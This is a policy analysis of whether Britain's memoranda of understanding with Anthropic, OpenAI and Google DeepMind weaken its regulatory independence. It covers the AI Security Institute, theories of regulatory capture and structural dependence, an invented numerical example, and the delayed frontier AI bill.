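# Do partnerships with AI companies compromise governments' regulatory independence?

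## What have governments agreed with AI companies, and what is regulatory independence?

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can write, program and carry out research tasks in almost any subject. There are only a few such firms, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (which is based in London but belongs to Google), and most are American. Most governments therefore rely on foreign firms for the technology and for much of what anyone knows about its dangers. Since 2025, some governments have signed partnerships with these firms. Britain has three, and the Australian Government (2026) published one with Anthropic in April 2026.

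Such a partnership usually takes the form of a memorandum of understanding, a short document in which two parties record what they intend to do together. It is not a contract, so neither side can go to court if the other does nothing, and anything that carries legal duties needs a separate agreement. Officials and company staff learn from it which joint projects their superiors support, and a minister and a chief executive can use it to announce the relationship publicly. People disagree about whether a non-binding document can change how a government regulates its partners.

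### Britain's three agreements

Britain signed with Anthropic first, on 13 February 2025. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, and Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025). Anthropic offered to help improve how citizens find government information and services online. It also offered its tools to British startups and universities, and data from its Economic Index, which tracks how people use its models across the economy. The government promised no money, but offered public services in which to try the technology, along with British research strengths and "data assets". On safety, the two sides agreed to continue Anthropic's existing research with AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, into what AI systems can do and what security risks they pose. The memorandum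 mentions investment only in a line about securing the supply chain for advanced AI and the country's future infrastructure.

The public-services part of the memorandum led to a project. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which signed for Britain, later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, starting with advice for people looking for work. Anthropic says the project builds on the memorandum.

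OpenAI's agreement is wider and vaguer. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), published on 21 July, covers possible uses of OpenAI's models throughout government, including in justice, defence and security, and education technology. OpenAI agreed to work with DSIT on ways to deliver the government's infrastructure priorities, and may take part in AI Growth Zones, areas that the government has marked out for data centres. OpenAI's existing partnership with AISI may also grow to include a programme for sharing technical information. The word "may" occurs five times in about a page of text and qualifies nearly every concrete proposal.

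In 2026 OpenAI, one of the government's partners, withdrew from an infrastructure investment that ministers wanted. It had planned a campus with Nscale, a British cloud provider, as one of the first big Growth Zone projects. OpenAI cited regulation and high energy costs, according to *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet*, a Bloomberg report published in The Straits Times that July. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, disputed that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive for large data centres. It is unclear from the report which rules OpenAI meant, and planning or grid rules would matter to a data centre at least as much as any AI law.

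The agreement with Google DeepMind is the longest and firmest of the three. Liz Kendall, Kyle's successor, and Demis Hassabis, the company's co-founder and chief executive, signed the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which DSIT published on 11 December 2025. It lasts 36 months, until about the end of 2028. British scientists get priority access to the company's research tools, such as AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for weather forecasting. For public services, the company will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer and try to develop a version of Gemini, its main model, that follows England's national curriculum. The government will work with the company to launch automated laboratories in Britain and deal with practical obstacles to them.

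The safety wording is stronger than in the other two agreements. Google DeepMind is to give the AI Security Institute (AISI) "priority technical access to its frontier models" and to exchange information on economic effects, emerging security risks and signs of accelerating progress. This does not promise pre-deployment access, which would let an outside body test a model before its release. The clause does not list models, set a timetable or specify any consequence if the company declines. AISI also made its own research agreement with the company. AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes shared access to data and ideas, joint publications, and early work on monitoring the written-out reasoning that a model produces before it answers. AISI therefore tests Google DeepMind's models while also co-authoring research with the company's researchers.

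The three memoranda contain nothing about AI regulation. The word "regulations" appears only in the Google DeepMind memorandum, twice, in clauses on procurement and data protection. No company agrees to accept future rules, and no minister agrees to hold them back. Nor does any clause protect the British government's freedom to pass AI laws.

All three memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding, but they do include safeguards for procurement. The Anthropic and OpenAI texts share an oddly worded assurance that the memorandum "does not prejudice against future procurement decisions". Under the more careful Google DeepMind version, taking part neither helps nor harms the company in any competition for contracts, and the parties state that they do not intend to create an organisational conflict of interest over future purchases. This wording addresses the difficulty a department might have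 in being both a company's partner and its customer. The same department was also responsible for policy on AI regulation, but the memorandum has no equivalent clause for that role.

These agreements are linked to large investments that they do not themselves include. In its press release on the Google DeepMind deal, DSIT (2025) noted that the memorandum included no financial commitments. In the same release, it credited the US-UK Tech Prosperity Deal, a technology pact from September 2025, with helping to secure more than £24.25 billion of private investment in November alone. The memorandum commits Google DeepMind to supporting that pact, and Fortune (2025) reported that the partnership built on a £5 billion investment commitment Google had made earlier in the year.

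Since then the companies have also begun to contribute directly to British security programmes. In the October 2026 Budget the government put £165 million into a National AI Biosecurity Initiative, and OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in model credits and access, according to *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the technology trade association techUK. At face value, the two firms' contribution could exceed the government's, though credits probably cost them less than that.

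### AISI and its place in government

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created AISI in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and it took its present name in February 2025. Its staff test AI models for dangerous abilities and try to break their safeguards. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a May 2026 New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, describes a team sending a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe for anthrax. Staff pass such findings to the company, which tries to fix the fault and reports back.

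AISI is well funded for its field. The New York Times reported that it had roughly 100 employees and £360 million in government backing. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, put its annual budget at about £66 million, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) estimated that its American equivalent gets about an eighth as much. The October 2026 Budget added another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

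AISI is not a regulator and has no legal power over companies. It describes itself as "a research organisation" on the web page that carries the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) by its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. It cannot fine a company or stop a release, and it has no statutory access power, the legal right to require a company to hand over a model or information for inspection. Ministers' language reflects this. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* says that when Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, warned that November of AI slipping out of human control, he "asked the AI companies to be transparent and responsible" and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation.

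Until July 2026 AISI belonged to DSIT, the department that signed all three memoranda. DSIT was also responsible for AI regulation policy and for attracting AI investment. For a time, one junior minister covered all three areas. The UK government's *Parliamentary Under-Secretary of State for AI and Digital Government* lists AISI, AI regulation and "AI opportunities" among the responsibilities of the post, which Feryal Clark held from 2024 to 2025. This came close to a dual mandate, in which one public body must both promote and regulate an industry, but DSIT wrote policy and left separate regulators, such as the data protection authority, to enforce existing law.

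Burnham partly broke up the arrangement when he took office by dissolving DSIT. According to the UK government's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI, AI strategy and the use of AI in the public sector moved to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Other AI responsibilities went to an enlarged business department. Narayan, now promoted to attend Cabinet, is a minister in both departments. He is responsible for AI policy and AI Growth Zones in the business department and for AISI in the Cabinet Office, according to the UK government's *The Rt Hon Kanishka Narayan MP*.

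Neither half of Narayan's portfolio mentions AI legislation, and outside accounts disagree about which department is now responsible for it. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT* places AI regulation in the business department, while MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026) reports that AI policy is moving to the Cabinet Office. AI legislation most likely falls under "AI policy" in the business half of the portfolio, but this is an inference.

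The claim that one department does everything is out of date, but it is roughly true that one minister does. AISI no longer shares a department with the officials who court data-centre investors. It now shares one with the officials who lead AI adoption across the civil service, and they have their own reasons to stay on good terms with the suppliers. AISI's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is also security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026), and part of the taskforce's job is to unlock AI's potential for growth.

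### Three parts of regulatory independence

Regulatory independence is a government's ability to make, apply and enforce rules for a company on its own judgement of the public interest. A regulator can be independent and still have regular contact with the companies it regulates, as a food inspector who talks to bakers every day can. Without any contact, it may lack the knowledge to regulate them well. For AI, it helps to split independence into three parts, because a partnership could strengthen one while weakening another.

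One part of regulatory independence is the *freedom to decide whether to make rules*. A government has this freedom if it can pass a law, or decline to, for reasons it would give in public, without first asking what a company might withdraw in response. In Britain the test case is the frontier AI bill, which would place binding duties on developers of the most powerful models. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding regulation of "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Ritchie, *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Labour won that election, but no bill has followed. This doesn't prove that the government has lost its freedom to decide, since a free government may also change its mind.

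Regulatory independence includes a government's ability to judge products on its own evidence. Officials who cannot examine a model have to take the developer's word for what it does. AISI exists so that they don't have to, and partnership with companies helps it do that job. The New York Times reported that AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for safety testing in April 2026. But the evidence is only partly the government's own if the company chooses which models the testers see, when, and for how long.

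One part of regulatory independence is willingness to enforce against a partner, by fining the company, delaying its product or publishing a finding it dislikes, even while another official is negotiating a data centre with it. This is the hardest part to observe in Britain because the government has never created the duties it would be enforcing. The evidence therefore has to come from related areas of law, other countries and older industries.

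A government can also lose this independence through regulatory capture or structural dependence. Regulatory capture occurs when an industry uses its influence to steer regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Structural dependence occurs when a government needs something a company controls, such as investment or access to models. This need can restrain the government even if nobody lobbies it.

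Critics of the partnerships claim that governments which want AI companies' money, models and goodwill will regulate them less. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and other campaign groups in the United States made a related complaint in a letter to Senate leaders. They called the companies' voluntary commitments a step forward but objected that these "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to" (ARI, 2026).

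To show that partnerships compromise regulatory independence, critics have to show that a government regulated less than it otherwise would have, and that the partnership or the dependence behind it was a cause. The cause is harder to establish. Bloomberg reported that Britain had tried since Brexit to attract foreign technology companies with lighter regulation than the European Union's, so this preference predates all of the memoranda. A government that already favors light rules will tend both to sign partnerships and to delay legislation, even if neither causes the other. Better evidence would be a government changing course after a company's threat or offer, or a difference in regulation between otherwise similar governments with and without such deals.

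Defenders of these partnerships answer that governments would write poor rules without access to the models or to people who understand them. Narayan (2026) made a version of this argument in an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. He said Britain's early laws on child labour in factories achieved little because the state could not enforce them until it created a factory inspectorate in 1833. He promised to "legislate wherever necessary" but placed more emphasis on expertise.

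Defenders of partnership, too, have to show that officials learned things from it that they could not have learned from models already on the market or by legal compulsion, and that this knowledge shaped rules or decisions. Narayan's own example makes it harder to show that compulsion would not have been enough, because the Act that created the factory inspectors also gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills.

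## How could a partnership make a government less willing to regulate?

None of Britain's three memoranda contains a promise to hold back regulation, so if they make ministers less willing to regulate, they do it indirectly. Officials might fear losing the money or the models that a company supplies. They might learn about AI mainly from the company and come to share its view of what needs fixing, or hope to work there one day. Or the company might lobby them more effectively than anyone else. Economists and political scientists have studied all these influences in older industries. Each would leave different evidence, and some are not regulatory capture.

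### The hope of investment

In *Politics and Markets* (1977), the political scientist Charles Lindblom argued that the need for private investment restrains governments. In a market economy, managers rather than officials decide where factories go, how many people work in them and which technologies get money. A government can forbid a company to do something but can't order it to invest, so it has to persuade it. Ministers facing elections need the jobs that investment brings, so they pay special attention to business, even when no company has asked them for anything. Lindblom called this the privileged position of business. *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on his work, gives as an example the dealings between Elon Musk and the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla opened a large factory.

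With AI, a minister might sign a partnership in the hope that a data centre will follow. Officials preparing a bill then warn that it might put the investor off, even though nobody at the company has said so, and the minister postpones the bill or asks for a gentler one. This would be structural dependence, although the partnership may not be its cause, since a government could want the data centre without one. But a public signing ties the minister's reputation to the relationship, which makes a later quarrel with the company more embarrassing.

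Governments may have more freedom to regulate than this account suggests. In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988) used a formal model to examine the theory and concluded that it is false in a static sense. With well-chosen taxes, a government can achieve almost any division of consumption between workers and owners while private investment continues. That result concerns redistribution rather than safety law, and it applies to policies already in place, not to laws whose contents investors are still waiting to learn. Britain's frontier AI bill might therefore deter more investment while it is pending than after it becomes law. If so, a government that cares about investment has a reason to pass it quickly.

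Direct evidence of this mechanism would mostly be in internal papers, such as advice to ministers that weighs a named investment against a particular duty, or successive drafts of a bill in which a clause disappears soon after an investor complains.

### Access that a company can withdraw

AISI can test a model before its release only if the developer agrees. If AISI's testers find a serious fault, or ministers propose a law that the developer dislikes, the developer could send its next model later or allow less time for testing without breaking any rule. Officials know this, and may soften a report or advise against a clause in a bill to keep their access to models. Outsiders would have trouble detecting this because they can't see what officials would otherwise have written.

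A company that shut AISI out would also lose expert security testing and the chance to tell customers that a government had examined its product. It might also persuade Parliament that voluntary access had failed. The threat of losing access is therefore probably weaker than the wording of the agreements implies, though officials who overestimate it may still act on it.

Researchers could look for this effect by comparing AISI's findings on models that companies lent it with its findings on models that anyone can download. It would be a bad sign if AISI described similar faults more mildly in the lent models, or if a company restricted AISI's access shortly after AISI criticised it.

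### A worked example

An invented example shows how these two fears combine. All the numbers are made up and the units are arbitrary.

A government is considering a safety law whose benefit to the public it values at B = 10. It now enjoys voluntary access to a company's models, worth A = 6, and expects investment worth I = 14. It thinks that passing the law would lose it both of these with probability p. It legislates only if the benefit exceeds the expected loss:

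B > p(A + I)

If p = 0.6, the expected loss is 0.6 × 20 = 12, which is more than 10, so the government does not legislate. In the table, p stays at 0.6 and the other terms change.

| Invented case | Benefit of the law | What the law puts at risk | Expected loss | Does the government legislate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access is voluntary | 10 | 6 + 14 = 20 | 12 | No |
| The law itself compels access | 10 | 14 | 8.4 | Yes |
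| Voluntary access has taught officials to write a better law | 13 | 20 | 12 | Yes |
| The government never had access | 10 | 14 | 8.4 | Yes |

The company in this example has made no threat, and the government is trying to serve the public. Holding back might even be the right choice if the investment is worth that much to the country. But the government has still lost some of its freedom to decide, because the company's likely reaction settled the matter even though the law's merits hadn't changed.

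The probability p is only officials' estimate, and the government would legislate if it were below 0.5. A company could stop the law without moving any money if it bluffed officials into raising their estimate from 0.4 to 0.6.

Defenders of partnerships say that access teaches officials things that make a law more valuable, and in the table this added value is enough to change the decision. But access also gives the government something to lose. For a government that never had access, the net benefit of legislating is 1.6. Access adds 3 to the benefit by making a better law possible, but it adds 3.6 to the expected loss, so the net benefit falls to 1. On these numbers, the government still passes a law, and a better one, but the partnership has made it slightly less willing to do so.

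If a government had the same knowledge and a legal right to access, the margin would be 4.6. This assumes that officials learn as much when they compel a company as when they cooperate with it. That may be wrong, because a company's engineers can explain a model in ways that no statute can require. The example also uses a single probability for both losses, but a real company might move its data centre and still share its models.

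### Relying on the company's expertise

A partnership could also change what officials believe, so that they no longer see much need for the law, which would lower B in the example.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a paper on technology and regulatory capture, describes a process that begins when policymakers recognise that they know too little and ask for help from those who know more. In AI, these are mostly the dominant technology companies, which have an interest in what policymakers conclude. The companies can truthfully describe the risks they have measured and the remedies they already use, and officials with no other source may assume there are no others.

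James Kwak, a law professor, called a related process cultural capture. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), he asked why American bank regulators had so often sided with the banks before the crash of 2007–2008, even though many of them seem to have believed they were serving the public. He argued that people give extra weight to views from their own group, from people of high status and from people they know socially. In one experiment he cited, trainee officers in the Swiss army trusted members of their own platoon more than members of others. In another, people who wore a "star" label after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the researchers had in effect assigned the labels at random.

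Kwak also describes a 2010 visit to a large bank by staff of America's new consumer finance agency. A bank executive introduced himself to a man who worked for the bank's regulator, thinking he was one of the visitors. The man replied, "No, I'm one of you."

This could happen in AI, because AISI's researchers have much the same training as the developers' researchers and publish jointly with Google DeepMind's. The companies are also prestigious, and officials may enjoy working with them. But a shared identity can also strengthen a public body. Kwak contrasts the bank regulators with the US Environmental Protection Agency, whose staff often join to protect the environment and whose self-image helps them resist industry. People who join AISI because they worry about dangerous AI may resist in the same way. A subtler risk is that they concentrate on the dangers that interest the developers'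 own safety teams and neglect others, such as lost jobs or misuse of personal data.

Kwak accepted in the 2014 chapter that in most cases nobody will be able to show that cultural capture decided an outcome. In *Cultural Capture in Black and White* (2016), he conceded the point completely, because regulatory decisions always have more than enough causes to explain them. Outsiders can at best look for a pattern. In 2003, for instance, an American bank regulator proposed to override state laws and received more than 2,700 comments. Most of those that were not form letters opposed the plan, but the regulator kept the core of it. A comparable pattern in AI would be officials repeatedly choosing the companies' definitions and test methods over objections from equally qualified outsiders.

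### Lobbying

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of how an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). Scholars now link the article with the idea of "regulatory capture", although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase.

Stigler argued that firms have more reason to organise than consumers do. A regulation may be worth a lot of money to each firm in an industry and cost each consumer almost nothing, so only the firms study the details. According to ProMarket (2021), firms also lobby, help to pay for election campaigns and offer politicians jobs after they leave office. A small group of producers does this more successfully than a large and scattered public, so the industry ends up with regulation "designed and operated primarily for its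 benefit", as Stigler put it. He thought this was what usually happened, which another ProMarket essay calls an overclaim. Even so, few industries have as small a group of producers as frontier AI.

Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, asked AI policy experts which kinds of influence they had seen. They held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, mostly with people in the United States, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. Four were with European experts, one of them British. They did not approach anyone who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. They showed each interviewee a list of mechanisms of influence and asked for examples and for which mattered most in AI policy. The final list has 15 mechanisms.

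Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Wei and colleagues use the term for companies' influence over which problems policymakers discuss and which standards or measurements they treat as normal. Direct advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence over academics came up in ten. Control of information, where a company knows far more than the government and chooses what to share, came up in nine. Most interviewees feared that industry influence would lead to weak rules or none. They mentioned Stigler's concern that rules would protect established firms from competition far less often.

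Most of the experts also did not think that the industry had already captured American AI policy, though many were uneasy about how much influence it had. The study records expert opinion from early 2024, mainly about the United States and a year before Britain signed its first memorandum. It shows which forms of influence the experts had noticed, but not whether any of these had changed a law.

Lobbying figures also suggest that industry influences AI policy. Wei and colleagues cite a count in which industry organisations had hired 85% of the lobbyists working on AI in Washington in 2023. In Brussels that year, industry accounted for 77% of the registered meetings that senior members of the European Commission held on AI. Because these figures measure only lobbying effort, a researcher who wanted to show an effect on a law would have to compare its drafts with company submissions and trace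 particular changes to them.

A partnership could make lobbying easier because company staff would meet regularly with the department that writes the rules. In a meeting about a chatbot for public services, they can also discuss a planned bill, and the official record may mention only the chatbot.

### Former ministers on the payroll

People who move between government and companies can influence policy in two ways. A minister who hopes for a well-paid job later may avoid upsetting a possible employer, and a former minister can give a new employer contacts and advice on how government works.

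Rishi Sunak, who created AISI as prime minister, became a part-time senior adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in October 2025. He said he would give his pay to a charity he had founded with his wife. Under conditions set by the committee that then vetted former ministers' jobs, he was not to use privileged information. He was also not to lobby the British government for either company, or advise on either company's bids for government contracts, until July 2026, two years after he left office.

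George Osborne, chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016, joined OpenAI soon after Sunak's appointments. The company announced his post in December 2025. He runs OpenAI for Countries, its programme for seeking agreements with governments. The rules on former ministers' jobs placed no conditions on him because they apply only for two years after a minister leaves office.

These appointments are weak evidence that ministers traded policy for jobs. Osborne left the Treasury when OpenAI was a few months old and had no product to sell. Sunak's government passed no frontier AI law, but he took his job at Anthropic 15 months after losing an election, and there is no public sign that he discussed a job with the company while he was prime minister. The companies' gains are easier to see. A former chancellor can get a meeting with almost any finance minister and knows what they want to hear. Records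 of whom the two men contacted during and after the two years of restrictions would show more than their job titles do.

People who move from AI companies into government also bring knowledge that officials need. Jade Leung, AISI's vice-chair, used to work at OpenAI. A rule against hiring such people would protect AISI's independence from the companies but weaken its ability to check their claims.

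### What counts as proof of capture

Critics of regulation often claim capture on thin evidence. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, two Harvard scholars, tried to set a higher standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014). On their definition, capture means that regulation moves consistently or repeatedly away from the public interest and towards the regulated industry's interests, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone who claims capture should therefore do the following:

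- give an account of the public interest that others could challenge and show to be wrong;
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's;
- show that the industry meant this to happen, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of the change.

Neither a motive nor a policy that happens to suit an industry is enough to prove capture. Carpenter and Moss illustrate this with a letter from 1892, in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the railways' new regulator. Olney wrote that it would in time come to take "the business and railroad view of things". The letter shows only that one man with a stake in the outcome expected capture, not that it happened, although scholars have quoted it as proof ever since.

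New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, calls their definition of capture exceptionally demanding and says that probably no case meets it without controversy. Carpenter and Moss suggest that the Civil Aeronautics Board, America's former airline regulator, comes closest, but they find the industry's role hard to prove even there. They accept that their standard may miss real cases, but think false accusations are the more common mistake.

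Stigler wrote about industries that acquire regulation to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss add "corrosive capture", in which firms weaken rules or get officials to stop enforcing them. They think it is more likely inside an agency than in decisions that voters have endorsed at elections. The British case fits neither setting neatly, because elected ministers decide whether to introduce the frontier AI bill, but they were elected on a manifesto that promised one.

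Capture differs from structural dependence because it requires intent and action by the company. In the worked example, the law fails even though the company does nothing, so this definition does not count it as capture, however bad the result for the public. Critics who say that AI companies have captured the British government therefore have to identify something the companies did. Those who say that Britain depends on the companies don't have to do this, but they still have to rule out Britain's older preference for light rules as the explanation.

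Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) use the word "capture" more broadly in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They listed 27 mechanisms, from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do, and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of the articles in a private discussion forum, and the other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The team found 249 instances in 89 of the articles. Ten of these instances, including three in Britain, concerned people who moved between government and industry. The most common groups of mechanisms were attempts to influence public debate and attempts to get around the law.

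The numbers depend heavily on judgement and on the choice of articles. Two people labelled each article separately. At first they agreed fully on only 21 of the 100 articles and had no mechanism in common on 35, and they settled the differences by discussion. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles from the forum but only 3% of those from Reuters. The study describes how news reports portray capture, and Birhane and colleagues state that they do not measure how much capture occurs. Their data also cannot show whether any of the mechanisms changed a rule. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, many of the 249 instances would be possible means of capture, and some would be ordinary lawbreaking.

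Both studies also leave out much of what worries critics in Britain. Birhane and colleagues counted economic pressure on a government only where a company made an explicit threat. Wei and colleagues list private threats among their 15 mechanisms but set them aside in their findings as less relevant to the United States. So a minister's unspoken fear that a company will build its data centre elsewhere would hardly show up in either study.

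### When developers ask for rules

Defenders of partnership can point out that the companies now say they want binding rules. OpenAI called for mandatory national regulation in September 2026, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for binding rules in November. If they mean it, a government doesn't help its partners by declining to regulate, and p in the worked example would fall. At p = 0.3, the expected loss would be only 6, and the government would pass the law.

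But a firm can gain from regulation, especially if it helps write the rules. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's point that even useful safety rules can favour large companies. Testing a new drug to the standard American law requires is expensive, and a big manufacturer can afford this more easily than a small one. The banking reforms that followed the 2008 crash similarly drove many smaller banks out of business.

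It is unclear how well this fits AI. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought regulatory barriers hardly matter when training a leading model costs a billion dollars, because that cost already keeps most competitors out. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, says that in recent decades technology firms have rarely lobbied for rules to shut out competitors. It also warns that many other groups, such as doctors, lawyers and teachers, would try to steer an AI regulator to protect their own work.

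A more likely benefit for the developers is influence over what the rules contain. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want the law to codify what they already do, which would require little change from them and force their competitors to match it. In the United States, a national law can also override stricter state laws, and Carpenter and Moss describe how officials under George W. Bush used this power to deregulate. None of this shows that OpenAI or Amodei is insincere. Another of Wei and colleagues' interviewees thought that some companies accept that public safety should come first. But Wei and colleagues also report that many firms support AI regulation in public and are much less supportive in private.

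These appeals are limited evidence about Britain because they came late. Labour had promised its bill more than two years before OpenAI and Amodei spoke, so ministers spent most of the delay without knowing that the companies would ask for binding rules. OpenAI had also partly blamed regulation for dropping its British campus, so a minister could reasonably conclude that the company supports only some kinds of regulation. A published British bill that gave AISI a statutory access power and set penalties for refusing would be a better test of the companies' support. They would have to support or oppose specific duties, and comparing their public statements with their private submissions would show how sincere their support was.

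## Why does Britain still have no law on frontier AI?

Labour promised a law of this kind in February 2024, five months before it came to power. Peter Kyle, then its technology spokesman, said a Labour government would introduce a statutory code to replace the voluntary testing agreement companies had made at Britain's AI Safety Summit the previous November. According to Silicon UK's *Labour Would Bring In Mandatory AI Safety Testing*, companies would have to tell the government when they planned to build a system above a certain level of capability. They would also have to run safety tests with independent oversight and share the results. Kyle said lawmakers and regulators had been "behind the curve" on social media and should not repeat the mistake with AI.

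Labour promised binding AI regulation in its June 2024 manifesto. In the King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's plans for Parliament, ministers said they would seek suitable legislation for developers of the most powerful models. But the list of bills published with the speech did not include one on AI, and the government gave no date for introducing one.

### The bill that never appeared

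Observers expected the bill before Christmas 2024. It would have required companies to submit large language models, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, to AISI for testing, according to City AM's *UK government aligns with US with AI regulation delays*. This would have given AISI a statutory power to access models, which it still lacks. Ministers never published a text, so it is unclear what would have happened to a model that failed or a company that refused.

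In late February 2025, Labour sources said that the bill would not come before the summer, but they disagreed about how far it had got. Computing's *Government delays new AI Bill for six months* quotes a senior party source who said there were still "no hard proposals", and refers to another who suggested that a bill had been ready before Christmas. If the bill was ready, somebody decided to hold it back, but if its contents were still undecided, slow work or disagreement inside government may have caused the delay.

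The government said publicly that AI regulation remained a priority and that a consultation would follow "in due course". No bill had appeared by summer, and by then Kyle was planning a broader bill for the next session of Parliament, to cover copyright as well as safety. That December, *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), a LabourList article by a Labour supporter of tighter rules, blamed "competing priorities" for the lack of progress.

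Parliament began a new session in 2026, and Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July, but neither led to the bill. In September, Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reported no progress on it under Burnham and frustration in the House of Lords that Starmer's government had not delivered the "comprehensive AI legislation" it had promised.

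### Parliament tries to fill the gap

By then, backbenchers and peers had begun to write their own proposals. In May 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, a government bill on protecting essential services from attack. It would have let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems that posed a catastrophic risk. Eleven MPs supported it, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*, but the government did not. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones later proposed similar powers in the Lords, as ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* reported. The Cabinet Office rejected the idea, telling the BBC that Britain cannot "simply turn AI off" and that blocking access would not stop people from developing or misusing such systems elsewhere, according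 to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

Other peers tried to fill the gap left by the absence of a frontier AI bill. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* describes three amendments by Lionel Tarassenko on statutory powers for AISI. John Birt, supported by the Conservative peer Chris Holmes, proposed a single regulator for cyber security. Holmes had earlier proposed a single AI regulator in his Artificial Intelligence (Regulation) Bill, which Westminster Brief lists at first reading, a formal stage with no debate. Ministers have resisted a single regulator and prefer to leave AI to the existing regulators of each sector.

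In September Sobel introduced a private member's bill, one proposed by an individual MP rather than the government. It would ban the development and use of artificial superintelligence, defined as AI that can seriously damage British security by getting round the authorities responsible for it. It would also control "precursors", resources that could contribute to such a system, and create criminal offences punishable by large fines or prison, according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill goes much further than Labour's original plan, which would have required companies to let officials test their models but would not have banned any line of research.

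Private members' bills rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually need government support. The Commons scheduled the second reading of Sobel's bill, its first proper debate, for 13 November, and Mondaq thought the bill unlikely to progress much further without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers nevertheless urged Burnham to back a ban, according to The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026).

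On 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party group of MPs and peers, called for a government bill on AI. The committee objected in its press release, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, that regulators cannot test AI systems before release or stop the release of dangerous ones. It wanted one AI regulator to enforce duties that rise with the level of risk. It also proposed banning some uses of personal data, subliminal techniques and the development of very powerful systems such as superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. Ministers had two months to answer its 20 recommendations (Rijo, 2026, *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*).

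These initiatives are more closely connected than they look. Sobel chairs the human rights committee, and Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member of the committee, supported Sobel's May amendment. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter regulation, drafted Sobel's bill and backed the amendment, so companies are not the only organised lobby in this debate.

The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, which has Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat members, gave a better sign of wider concern. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November, says that Britain "does not have a legislative framework for frontier AI safety and governance". The committee identified ten gaps, including no statutory access to models, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt deployment. It argued that stronger safeguards would help growth, because people will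 not adopt AI they do not trust.

### Burnham's guardrails

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that AI was at a tipping point. He had been alarmed that weekend by an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said AI tools had enabled, and by a letter from AISI's directors. He admitted he "had to be persuaded" to appoint an AI minister to the Cabinet in July, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as a "largely peripheral" issue for him when he took office.

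10 Downing Street set out four "guardrails" on which Burnham wants international agreement:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

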